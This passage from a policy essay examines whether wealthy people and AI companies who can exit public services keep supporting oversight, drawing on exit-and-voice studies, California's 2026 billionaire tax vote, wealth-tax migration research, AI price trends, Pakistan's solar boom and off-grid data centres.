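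A fall in price would most affect the people who can't afford to leave. If AI made private doctors much cheaper, some of the health service's more persistent critics could be among the first to go. Hirschman feared losing such critics, although none of these studies measured how often they complained after leaving.

A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who leave would fall silent. *Testing Hirschman’s exit, voice, and loyalty model* describes a British survey about publicly funded doctors in which researchers varied how many alternatives patients had. The number of alternatives did not affect whether people said they would speak up. When the provider responded to a complaint, people were more satisfied and less inclined to leave. Respondents were answering about imagined situations and may behave differently when they are dealing with their own doctor and paying for the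 alternative.

The effect of making it easier to leave may also depend on how hard leaving was before. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, leaders should respond to unhappy members both when leaving is easy and when it is impossible. The problem arises when leaving is possible but difficult, which is the position school vouchers are likely to put people in. If that is right, AI tutoring that surgeons could afford but cleaners could not could harm a public school more than tutoring that everyone could afford.

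### People who are about to move

Moving away was much more clearly linked to voting. In the first year of the British survey, people who expected to move were considerably less likely to say they had voted in local elections.

| How likely to move | Said they had voted locally |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 63.4% |
| Fairly likely | 70.3% |
| Neither | 72.6% |
| Fairly unlikely | 79.4% |
| Very unlikely | 81.4% |

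Young people move more and vote less, which accounts for some of this 18-point gap. But a link remained after Dowding and John allowed for gender, race, age, income and education. Their explanation is that people who are about to leave won't benefit from better local services, so voting for them isn't worth the time.

Other results from the same survey fit that explanation badly. People who expected to move were also less likely to vote in general elections, though a family that moves from Leeds to Bristol keeps the same national government. A smaller stake in the council should also have made people leaving for another council's area vote less than people moving a few streets away, but Dowding and John found no difference in voting between the two groups. Those leaving the area complained more and were more likely to have joined a protest.

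Frequent moves may explain the gap better. Tenants move often and may not be registered to vote at their current address, and the comparison of voters did not control for home ownership. Dowding and John conclude that people planning to move participate less in every kind of local political activity. But after controlling for personal characteristics, they found no link between plans to move and a combined measure of meetings, protests, petitions and lobbying with neighbours.

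Whatever they do beforehand, people who move away lose their vote in the old town, while people who go private keep theirs.

### Bottled water and distrust

Bottled water looks like an exception. Americans who drink it have bought a substitute without moving away, as British private patients have. But Teodoro, Zuhlke and Switzer (2022), in *Speaking Up or Opting Out*, a chapter of their book *The Profits of Distrust*, found that they are less politically engaged, and that voting rates fall as bottled water consumption rises. An episode summary from the radio station WORT, *The Surprising Politics Behind Tap Water vs. Bottled Water* (2022), adds that they are less likely to join demonstrations or contact elected officials.

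Teodoro and colleagues describe a vicious circle, which Teodoro explained in a 2023 talk, the City Club of Cleveland's *Not Just a Pipe*:

1. The water supply fails, or people hear that it has failed somewhere else.
2. They trust government less.
3. They buy bottled water instead of complaining, because they don't expect anyone to listen.
4. They withdraw from politics.
5. Officials then have less money and less reason to fix the supply, so it fails again.

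Fairly large differences between groups support the first steps. Among people who had never had a problem with their tap water, 22 per cent drank bottled water, compared with 28 per cent of those who had experienced burst mains or low pressure. Trust in government was 10 to 25 per cent lower among people who had had problems with their tap water, after adjusting for party, age, race and gender. Teodoro compares this to the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans. Almost half of the Black respondents drank mainly bottled water.

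The step from buying bottled water to political withdrawal is less secure, because nobody assigned bottled water at random. In the circle itself, distrust comes before both. A man who thinks the city is incompetent or hostile has no reason to drink its water or write to its mayor. In that case, distrust causes his silence, and he wouldn't start voting if he could no longer buy bottled water.

Some of the book's evidence suggests that political exclusion came before the switch to bottled water. In 1965 the Voting Rights Act gave special federal protection to voters in 39 of North Carolina's 100 counties, and other researchers found that Black turnout later rose in those counties. The same counties now have lower bottled water sales than the rest of the state, by about $5 million a year. They may differ in other ways, but bottled water can't have caused a legal decision made in the 1960s. Teodoro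 and colleagues also found that racial and ethnic minorities were less likely to complain to the utility when their tap water failed, which they trace to a long history of marginalisation.

A failing water supply may also keep people from voting, whether or not they buy bottled water. *There is Something in the Water* (López Moskovits, 2025), a study of the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, concludes that a sudden failure of government can lower turnout.

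Water quality may suffer if people do fall silent. *When Trust Pays* (2022), another chapter of the same book, links higher voter turnout to fewer violations of water quality rules. Teodoro and colleagues argue that officials respond to voters because voters can punish them, but that governments are badly suited to respond to lost customers. This too is a correlation, and a prosperous town might have both higher turnout and a better treatment plant.

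The different results make more sense given why people used the substitute. The Indian families won their vouchers in a lottery, so distrust of the state didn't affect who got one. The British private patients were somewhat less satisfied with public services than others, but people can be unhappy with a waiting list and still believe that votes count. Many of the Americans buying bottled water had apparently already given up on government. Buying a substitute doesn't seem to silence people by itself, though it can be a sign that they no longer expect government to listen.

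### From parents and patients to billionaires

Few, if any, of these people belonged to an elite. The Indian respondents had less than four years of schooling on average. The British panel roughly resembled the general population, so it would have included very few people with great wealth or high office. In America, the poor buy more bottled water than the rich, who more often filter their tap water, usually for the taste.

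The studies of movers and water drinkers probably overstate the risk that billionaires and AI executives will fall silent. An ordinary family that leaves California loses its votes and most of its influence there, but a company founder who moves to Texas can still donate to Californian campaigns, and the company can still employ lobbyists in Sacramento. People like the wealthy Chicagoans surveyed in 2011, many of whom had recently been in touch with an elected official, are also unlikely to feel the despair behind much bottled water buying.

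In *How distrust in government leads to civic engagement*, Teodoro told the Center for Public Integrity that spending on private schools and private security can also come from distrust of public services. But a rich family might trust the police and still hire a guard because it owns valuable paintings.

The change in opinion that Davies found may also be smaller among the rich. The Indian winners came to view private provision more favorably partly because it was new to them. A technology executive who has bought private services for years would probably learn little from buying another.

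The studies could also make elite exit look safer than it is. A family with a school voucher still needed the state for food rations, hospitals and the police, so it still had reasons to vote, but a billionaire can replace many services at once. Officials might not notice when one villager stops attending meetings, but a school board that loses its best-connected parent may lose the only person who could get the governor on the phone. That parent might keep voting, donating and lobbying on everything else, so surveys of general political activity would show no change.

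A better test would follow senior officials and very rich families before and after they stopped using a public service, and count their comments about that service separately from their other political activity. Even this would provide only indirect evidence about AI oversight.

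## Whether threats to leave weaken the rules

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires. Some billionaires had said they were leaving the state because of it, an unusually visible threat to leave. The measure had nothing to do with AI oversight, though it would have taxed several people who control AI companies.

### The tax and the departures

A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored the tax to replace about $100 billion in federal health funding that it expected California to lose over five years. According to *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026), anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and had at least $1.1 billion at the end of that year would have owed a one-time tax of 5 per cent of their wealth, payable over five years. People with between $1 billion and $1.1 billion would have paid a lower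 rate. The final text came out on 26 November 2025, so billionaires had about five weeks to leave the state before the residency date.

Fortune (2026) counted six prominent billionaires who announced that they had left in time. They were Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel, the lender Don Hankey, Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick and the film director Steven Spielberg. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, also counted six departures and calculated that these removed $536 billion, nearly 30 per cent of the wealth the state could have taxed.

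But announcing a move is easier than completing one. To stop being a resident for tax purposes, a billionaire has to give up most personal and business ties to California. Buying a house in Florida isn't enough. Boll and colleagues think Page might be able to show that he left in time, because he has reportedly spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025. Brin reportedly divides his time between Nevada and California and still works at Google in Silicon Valley, so he was very likely still a resident.

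Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced a move to Florida in February 2026, according to *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an essay on the Hoover research. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that by October he had promised to stay in California for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances". In return, Meta would give him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

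### What California stood to lose

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, warned that California's proposed wealth tax would drive the state's richest residents away. Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* that he tried to negotiate it off the ballot. His warning mattered because California's budget relies heavily on income tax from rich people.

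Billionaires pay little of that tax. Boll and colleagues estimate that they pay about $3.2 billion a year, or 2.4 per cent of the state's income tax revenue. Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Google wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay. On average, billionaires pay 0.2 per cent of their wealth in income tax each year. Even if they all left California for good, it would take 25 years for the lost income tax to equal what a 5 per cent wealth tax would raise.

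The Hoover researchers, by contrast, expected the tax to raise about $30 billion but leave the state $38.9 billion worse off overall. Much of the disagreement is about how long the state would lose income tax from people who leave. Boll and colleagues say the Hoover paper treats departures as permanent and discounts future losses by 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, losing $1 billion a year for ever is equivalent to losing $67 billion today, while losing it for five years is equivalent to losing less than $5 billion.

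Boll and colleagues argue that a permanent response to a one-time tax makes no economic sense. They say that if no further wealth tax came, some billionaires would return and new ones would emerge. Their argument is reasonable if people believe the tax will happen only once, but the union was already willing to try again if it lost. Emmanuel Saez had also given the tax's sponsors unpaid advice, so his estimate is not neutral. The state's analysts expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue, followed by a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year.

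Anyone who left California after 1 January would still have owed the tax, so by the time of the vote, a threat to leave was mainly a warning about lost income tax and about what would happen if the state taxed wealth again.

### The money and the result

The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, including more than $100 million from Brin. Hwang puts total spending by billionaires at $378 million and reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. This was cheap compared with the tax. Page and Brin held almost a quarter of Californian billionaires' $2.3 trillion, so together they faced a bill of roughly $28 billion.

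Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9 to 47.1 per cent in the semi-official count of 9 November, which the state had not yet certified. The gap was about 630,000 votes out of nearly 11 million.

The same committee backed two rival measures. Proposition 41 would have added rules for special taxes, including a state audit before some of them could go to voters. It lost, according to KGTV's *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports* (2026). Proposition 42 bans new taxes on financial assets, business holdings and other personal property. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reports that on 13 November the measure was 2.6 points ahead with about 96 per cent of votes counted, and that the Associated Press said it was set to pass.

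Even with a narrow majority, the billionaire tax might not have taken effect. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, had warned that courts could block Proposition 40 if Proposition 42 got more "yes" votes, and Proposition 42 got about 450,000 more. The union plans another attempt in 2028, but voters would now have to amend the state constitution first, so billionaires are better protected than they were before the tax was proposed.

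### How the four views fare

Hirschman's early argument that people who leave stop speaking up fits this case poorly. Brin began moving out of California and became the largest known donor in the campaign. But the argument was about customers who abandon a service, and Brin, who may owe billions of dollars, has a much stronger reason to speak up than a shipper who has switched from rail to lorries.

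Newsom behaved much like the ruler in Bates and Lien's model, who makes concessions to people whose wealth can move. Whether that counts as better accountability depends on how people view the tax. Someone who considers it an arbitrary seizure will see the threat to leave as a useful check, but to a patient who relies on the state for health care, it looks more like about 250 people getting their way.

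Proposition 40 best fits the prediction that elites stay in politics and fight. That prediction would also have fitted if nobody had been able to leave, because people usually resist large tax bills. The case is therefore good evidence that billionaires who leave can remain powerful opponents, but it doesn't show that leaving made them hostile.

On the fourth view, billionaires would have little enthusiasm for the tax, because most of the money would have paid for other people's health care, which billionaires with private doctors don't need. But Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and one of the four richest Californians, said in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with the tax.

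### Separating the threat from the money

One vote can't show whether the threat or the money defeated the tax, because both came largely from the same people. The money also helped spread the threat, so a voter who saw an advertisement about fleeing billionaires was responding to both. Separating their effects would require similar votes in which rich opponents threatened to leave but spent little, or spent heavily without threatening to leave.

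Other measures provide rough comparisons. The defeat of Proposition 41 suggests that the committee's money couldn't win every contest. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, even though people can escape a state income tax by moving. Fear of losing rich taxpayers was evidently not enough to defeat every tax on them.

Newsom's opposition may have mattered too. *Environmental groups wanted to hit California's wealthy with an extra tax* (Ronayne, 2022) reports that in 2022 he campaigned against a tax on incomes above $2 million that would have paid for electric cars, and voters rejected it. A simpler explanation, given by Walters (2026) in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, is that Californians have a long record of rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot.

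Some voters may have worried about their own savings. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that supporters of Proposition 42 advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. A poll cited in ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) found that roughly seven in ten voters aged 65 and over opposed Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, while most voters under 30 supported it. The tax applied only to billionaires and exempted most pension assets, but retirees who had seen the advertisements might not have known that.

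### How many rich people move

Few rich Americans move to another state in a given year. Cristobal Young, Charles Varner and two Treasury economists studied tax returns from 1999 to 2011. In a typical year, about 500,000 households reported an income of at least $1 million, and around 12,000 of them, or 2.4 per cent, moved to another state, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Do High State Taxes Drive Away Millionaires?*. The rate was 2.9 per cent for the general population and 1.9 per cent for people who earned at least $1 million in eight or more of the years, according to ITEP, a left-leaning tax research group. Apart from moves to Florida, differences in state tax rates had no effect on where millionaires went.

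Young and Lurie's later study, *Taxing the Rich*, examined what keeps rich people in place using two events: a 2017 federal tax law that made low-tax states more attractive, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which weakened people's ties to their offices and friends. Taxes influenced some moves, but local ties mattered more. According to Equitable Growth's *Taxing the rich*, the mobile minority were relatively young, unmarried and childless, and made their money from capital rather than work. This may help explain why Page, who no longer runs Google, could move more easily than Zuckerberg, who still runs Meta.

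Economists often measure such responses with a semi-elasticity, e. If e is 10, adding one percentage point to an annual wealth tax shrinks the taxable wealth by 10 per cent because people leave. Suppose the tax rate is τ and the taxable wealth is Z, so that revenue is τZ. A small rise in the rate, dτ, brings in Z dτ from existing taxpayers but loses eτZ dτ as some of them leave. The change in revenue is

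Z(1 − eτ) dτ

so revenue keeps growing until τ = 1/e. When e is 10, that means a tax of 10 per cent a year.

A more realistic tax of 1 per cent a year would drive away a tenth of the wealth, so it would raise 0.9 per cent of the original wealth instead of 1 per cent. California would also lose the income tax on the wealth that left, which is 0.02 per cent of the original wealth (0.2 per cent of a tenth). The state would therefore keep 88 cents of every dollar it would have collected if nobody had moved. Boll and colleagues calculate that e would have to exceed 500 before even a small wealth tax lost California money.

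Studies of regional wealth taxes in Spain and Switzerland put e at around 10, though they cover millionaires rather than billionaires. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller response to national taxes in Sweden and Denmark, where one extra percentage point of tax reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent in the long run. Moving abroad is harder than moving to another region, so the regional estimate is probably a better guide to California.

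The Swedish study also found that a one-point rise in the wealth tax would reduce national employment by only 0.02 per cent, because so few owners left. When an entrepreneur who paid the tax did leave, employment in that person's firms fell by 33 per cent, but other Swedish firms absorbed 45 per cent of the firms that closed. For each extra dollar the tax raised, Sweden lost 22 cents because people moved and 54 cents because people saved less, avoided tax or evaded it. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that threats to leave get far more attention than their economic effects deserve.

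The evidence from Norway is less reassuring. In 2022 it raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 per cent and increased taxes on dividends. In *Curbing Tax Flight?*, Blandhol (2025) compared households worth more than 100 million kroner, or about $10 million, with moderately wealthy ones whose average wealth tax barely changed. The share of the richer group that left the country rose from 0.2 per cent a year to more than 2 per cent in the year of the reform. Those who left had paid about 2.3 per cent of all wealth tax the year before.

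Blandhol's model predicts that Norway's wealth tax revenue will eventually fall by more than 80 per cent, mostly because people leave, although a tax on leaving would reduce the loss. So far, revenue has risen despite the departures (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Both findings can be right if the losses build up slowly, but the forecast depends on people continuing to leave at an unusual rate. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) argues that the Norwegian wave was a one-off "tipping event". If so, neither the surge nor the calm years before it are a good basis for predicting the effect of the next tax.

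Average responses are also a poor guide to California because so few people hold so much of the wealth. A governor who knows that rich people seldom move can still worry about one of them leaving. The four richest had 41 per cent of all billionaire wealth there in July 2026. Boll and colleagues estimate that the departure of four billionaires before the deadline would have reduced revenue from $104 billion to $89 billion, mostly because Page was one of the four.

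### Threats over AI rules

An AI company often can't escape a rule by moving its headquarters. A law that covers every AI model on sale in a place also applies to developers based elsewhere. To avoid it, they have to stop selling there and lose customers. California's corporate tax works similarly: a company that makes a fifth of its American sales in the state pays tax there on a fifth of its American profits, wherever its owner lives.

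This may be why OpenAI's best-known threat to leave didn't last. In May 2023, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's draft AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models.

Meta did withhold a product from the EU. In July 2024 it said it wouldn't release its new models that handle images as well as text there, because European regulation was too unpredictable, and its licence that autumn excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, but many other companies and some governments had also asked for changes, so it is hard to say how much Meta's decision contributed.

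California's proposed AI safety law of 2024, SB 1047, is a closer parallel to Proposition 40. OpenAI warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed a lighter law on frontier models. The threat of departures may have influenced him, but months of lobbying by companies that stayed may have as well.

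Elon Musk supported SB 1047 weeks after announcing that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas. He had his own AI company and may have wanted rules that bound his competitors too. But his example shows that someone leaving a state over other policies can still favour regulating AI there.

Investors kept putting money into Californian AI companies despite the prospect of the billionaire tax. Firms based in the state received 48 per cent of American start-up investment on average between 2006 and 2024, and 82 per cent in the first half of 2026, largely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Because investors are still willing to fund growth in California, a threat by those companies to leave over a moderate rule would be less convincing.

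The industry can influence AI rules without threatening to leave. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict state regulation and started with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Unlike the fight over Proposition 40, where rich opponents vastly outspent supporters, the debate over AI rules has drawn substantial industry money on both sides. The side favoring lighter regulation started with more.

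## How far AI lets the rich do without others, and which harms they can escape

A billionaire who moves from California to Florida still relies on American courts, banks, hospitals and power lines. AI would reduce that reliance only if it could supply such services privately, and well enough for people who can already afford the best. As of late 2026, it supplies advice, teaching and paperwork at very low prices, but does much less for services that require buildings, wiring or the power to compel people.

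The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, a model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32 per cent a quarter.

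This change matters more to a nurse than to a billionaire, and the nurse can get much the same technology. The best open models that run on a home graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The very best models remain expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that a fixed level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the price of running the leading models rises 3- to 18-fold. Rich people can therefore buy a head start of some months, but a public school can soon afford the same performance.

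Test scores also overstate how much human work AI can replace. Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A reader of their article pointed out that the price leaves out retries, checks and the person who approves the result. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its staff's tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee. Models are improving quickly, so that result may not last.

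### Teachers, doctors, lawyers and guards

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, uses AI software to teach the core subjects in about two hours a day. Its Austin campus charged roughly $40,000 a year in 2025, when a chatbot that could explain the same algebra cost about $20 a month. Most of the difference pays for adults, a building and the company of other children. Parents who teach at home with a chatbot save that money, but they still need exam boards and universities to recognise what their children have learned.

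Rich Americans have long been able to pay from about $2,000 to tens of thousands of dollars a year for a doctor who answers the phone at night. AI gives almost anyone some of the same help, such as explaining a blood test or suggesting what a rash might be, but it can't set a broken leg. A man who has a heart attack on a country road needs an ambulance and the nearest emergency department, however much he pays his own doctor. He also relies on regulators to keep dangerous drugs off the market and on thousands of strangers to take part in drug trials.

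AI can draft a contract for far less than a lawyer charging hundreds of dollars an hour, and it has begun to help decide disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. AI may let a company avoid a trial this way, but if the losing builder refuses to pay, the company still has to ask a public court to seize the money.

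Meta has spent more than $20 million a year protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family. AI can watch cameras and fly drones, so it may replace some guards, but in most countries only the state can investigate a kidnapping and imprison the kidnapper. Guards can also be disloyal. The writer Douglas Rushkoff has described a meeting at which five wealthy men asked him how to keep their guards loyal after society collapsed. An owner who used armed robots instead would have to trust whoever wrote and updated their software.

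### Insurance for people who can prove they are healthy

Better data may do more than cheap advice to draw people away from shared institutions. In *The Data Revolution and the Transformation of Social Protection*, Iversen and Rehm (2021) argue that much of the support for public insurance depends on people not knowing who is likely to need it.

Private insurers have traditionally known less than their customers about each customer's health. An insurer that can't tell who is likely to get sick has to charge everyone the same price. Healthy people find that price too high and leave, so the average cost of covering those who remain rises. The insurer then raises the price, and more people leave. A state can stop this by making everyone pay. People who don't know their own risks have little reason to object, because any of them might turn out to need the money.

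Data that shows who is healthy could weaken support for public health insurance. Suppose nine people will each need about $1,000 of medical care a year and a tenth person will need $11,000. A public scheme charges everyone the average, $2,000. If the nine can prove that they are healthy, a private insurer can cover each of them for little more than $1,000. The nine, a large majority, then have a reason to vote against the public scheme. Real health costs are also very uneven. In 2009, about half of American health spending went on 5 per cent of people.

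Privacy laws don't prevent this, because healthy people gain by volunteering their data. The life insurer John Hancock, for example, has based part of its premiums on data from activity trackers that it gives to customers. Anyone who refuses to share is grouped with the sickest people and pays higher premiums, which gives the healthiest of those who refused a reason to share too. AI speeds up the process by sorting people into risk groups more accurately.

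Iversen and Rehm tested part of the argument on life insurance in 22 rich countries between about 1983 and 2013. They had no direct measure of what insurers knew, so they used early deaths from disease to estimate how well each country diagnosed illness. Moving from the worst information to the best was associated with a life insurance market about 8 per cent larger in the long run, and the association was stronger in countries that often had right-wing governments. Iversen and Rehm don't claim to have shown causation. Countries with fewer early deaths may also have richer people who buy more of every financial product. And because governments provide little life insurance, growth in the market doesn't show that people are leaving public schemes.

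Iversen and Rehm also expect much of social insurance to survive. Governments can forbid insurers to charge sick people more. A recession puts many people out of work at once, which could bankrupt a private unemployment insurer. Young people may not trust a company to still cover them on the same terms in fifty years. Older people who have paid into a public scheme for decades want something back from it. Where such obstacles keep private insurers out, Iversen and Rehm predict more conflict over public schemes, not their disappearance.

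The argument applies better to a healthy accountant than to a billionaire, who can pay for an operation without insurance. It also concerns a service that redistributes money between its users, and AI oversight does that far less directly.

### Leaving the grid in Pakistan

Pakistan's experience with cheap Chinese solar panels did not involve AI, but it shows what can happen to everyone else when a substitute quickly becomes cheap. Imports rose from about 7.6 gigawatts in 2023 to 16.9 gigawatts in 2025, and households, farms and firms bought most of the panels without waiting for the state, according to The Friday Times' *Pakistan's Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026). They wanted to escape high electricity prices and an unreliable supply.

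Most of the cost of Pakistan's grid is fixed. The government has promised to pay power stations for being available, even if no one uses their electricity. *New power tariff to deter solar shift* (Rana, 2026) quotes the power minister as saying that 75 per cent of generation costs are fixed. Suppose ten identical households share a grid that costs 1,000 rupees a month, of which 750 are fixed. Each pays 100 rupees. If two of them stop using the grid, the total falls only to 950 rupees, and the remaining eight pay almost 119 each. The higher bill gives a third household a reason to leave.

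Most solar households do without the grid only during the day. Under net metering, they could sell spare electricity to the grid at close to the price they paid for grid power, then draw power after dark. According to Arab News' *Pakistan power minister warns solar net-metering may raise national costs*, the energy ministry said that only 0.6 per cent of electricity customers used net metering, and that 80 per cent of them were in affluent parts of big cities.

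Estimates of the cost that net metering shifts to other customers in Pakistan vary widely. Nukta's *How net metering is shifting Pakistan’s power costs onto grid consumers* reports that the government's Power Division put it at 159 billion rupees by December 2024, or 1.5 rupees a unit. Zamir's *Pakistan regulator reviews net metering rules amid solar surge* reports that officials at a regulator's hearing gave a figure of 270 billion rupees a year. But in *From Net Metering to Net Billing*, Ilyas and Aftab (2026), two economists at a government research institute, estimate an increase of only 0.1 to 0.5 rupees a unit.

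Part of the gap is probably because Ilyas and Aftab concentrate on the electricity that households sell back, while the larger figures may also include electricity that households no longer buy. The ministry also has a motive to blame solar panels for older failures. Ilyas and Aftab found the worst financial stress in utilities that lose a lot of power on the way to customers and fail to collect bills. The most troubled utility, in Quetta, took in hardly any solar electricity, while Lahore's took in by far the most and was in better shape.

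People with solar panels kept their political influence. According to IEEFA's *Net Metering Reforms and Grid Challenges Amid Pakistan’s Solar Rise* (2025), the government tried in 2025 to cut the price it paid them from 27 rupees a unit to 10, but paused the plan after the public, political parties, businesses and panel installers objected. Panel owners were defending the terms on which they had left the grid, rather than asking for a better one. New rules in 2026 made a similar cut. By 5 December, Lahore's utility was moving solar users to the less generous terms, according to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026).

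The cut may push richer users further away. A household now gets about 11 rupees for selling a spare unit of electricity, but if it stores that unit in a battery, it avoids buying one in the evening for 40 to 55 rupees. Ilyas and Aftab warn that the grid could then lose its most valuable evening sales. The government has also responded by planning higher fixed charges for factories that use little of the capacity reserved for them. Rana describes a customer in Karachi who already owed 8,158 rupees for four units, and adds that the government hasn't dealt with the reasons people leave.

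An AI regulator has no comparable bill to share out, but Pakistan's experience suggests that people who partly leave an institution may keep lobbying it for policies that benefit them and leave those who stay worse off.

### Data centres with their own power plants

AI companies are leaving the grid too, on a much larger scale. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants to power American data centres directly, with over 115 gigawatts of planned capacity, more than twice California's peak demand. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and another 15.8 were under construction. But operating capacity had almost doubled since June, and Anthropic had gone from an insignificant buyer to one of the largest, according to Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than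 100 GW* (2026).

This form of exit is expensive. A private plant generally costs more than a grid connection, but a connection can take up to ten years and the companies are in a hurry. Some may use the plants only until the grid reaches them. As in Pakistan, other people may pay part of the cost, but here the reason is that demand from data centres could raise the price of gas, which about 60 per cent of American households use for heating or cooking. That demand has helped increase the gas power capacity under development in the United States by half, to 378 gigawatts, according to Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*.

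A data centre with its own turbines still needs a gas pipeline and permission to pollute the air. Elon Musk's company xAI has run dozens of gas turbines in Memphis since 2024, some without permits, and is still fighting over the turbines in court.

Chips are harder to replace than electricity. The most advanced ones depend on factories in Taiwan and on machines that only one Dutch company makes, and Epoch AI reports that demand still exceeds supply. Even a technology giant struggles outside this network. Huawei, which American export controls cut off from the best foreign chips, built a data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

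Few companies can pay for large AI data centres out of their own profits. A typical data centre that uses one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and in November it sold shares to the public. A listed company has to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's list of risks even included the possibility that its models are conscious, which might lead it to adopt new rules to protect them. These duties do make the company accountable, but to investors who want the share price to rise.

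AI companies also use the criminal law that protects everyone else. In November, Newsroom America reported that prosecutors had accused a former OpenAI engineer of bugging company meetings. OpenAI could not have put the engineer on trial itself, however good its own security.

AI companies are therefore far from self-sufficient, and governments have several ways to pressure them. Even so, the companies may not support AI oversight. A company can want honest courts, reliable chip suppliers and a healthy stock market and still oppose safety tests that delay its next model.

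### A city that needed its neighbours' permission

Building a private city can make the rich more dependent on local politicians, even though it seems to be about as far as they can go in leaving shared institutions. *Citizens defeat billionaires (for now)* (Duran, 2026), a commentary by a fierce critic of one such project, reports that a group of technology billionaires spent $900 million on 60,000 acres of Solano County, north-east of San Francisco, for a new city called California Forever. County rules made it hard to build a city on that land, and when the plans became public in 2023, local Democrats and Republicans joined forces against them.

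After failing to win over the county, the backers turned to the state. According to *Tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers in renewed push* (Wolffe and Yu, 2026), they hired well-connected Democrats and lobbied state leaders to let them avoid environmental reviews. This led to a bill, backed by Governor Gavin Newsom, to exempt 1,350 acres from California's main environmental law for a shipyard and factories. Supporters promised at least 10,000 jobs.

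On 25 August 2026, the county's supervisors voted 3–2 against it, ending the bill's chances for the year (Wolffe and Yu, 2026, *Solano supervisors say no to a shipyard deal for billionaire-backed California Forever*). Mitch Mashburn, who voted against, complained that the state had treated county officials like "the toddlers in the room". Some labour and tribal groups also felt left out.

The project has stalled but could still go ahead. Two of the supervisors who voted no agreed to look at the proposal again in 2027. Jones (2026) reports in *Suisun City closes deal to sell Main Street properties to California Forever* that the company was still buying buildings in the middle of nearby Suisun City a week after the vote. The project was also an issue in that city's November mayoral race, in which the incumbent led the early count, according to *Early results show Hernandez likely to keep Suisun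 mayoral seat* (Jones, 2026).

While planning their city, the billionaires needed government more than an ordinary home buyer does, and lobbied it harder. But Solano's residents could resist because local officials had a say and had to face voters. Duran mentions similar plans in Honduras, Greenland and Kazakhstan, and investors may succeed more easily where local people have less power to refuse. Data centres have also met local resistance, which led Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) to call the wider fight over AI a test of democratic accountability.

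### Which harms money can keep away

People who can't leave an institution may still be able to avoid the harm it exists to prevent. Whether the rich have a selfish reason to support AI oversight therefore depends partly on which harms they fear.

Job loss is the easiest harm for the rich to escape. If an AI system replaces an accountant in Leeds, her employer may save her salary, and the owner of the AI company may earn part of it. Owners would suffer if so many people lost their wages that sales collapsed, but they could still live on their savings. Elected politicians are more exposed, because a senator with thousands of unemployed constituents may lose the next election. Well-paid lawyers and programmers are also more exposed if they need their salaries to pay large mortgages.

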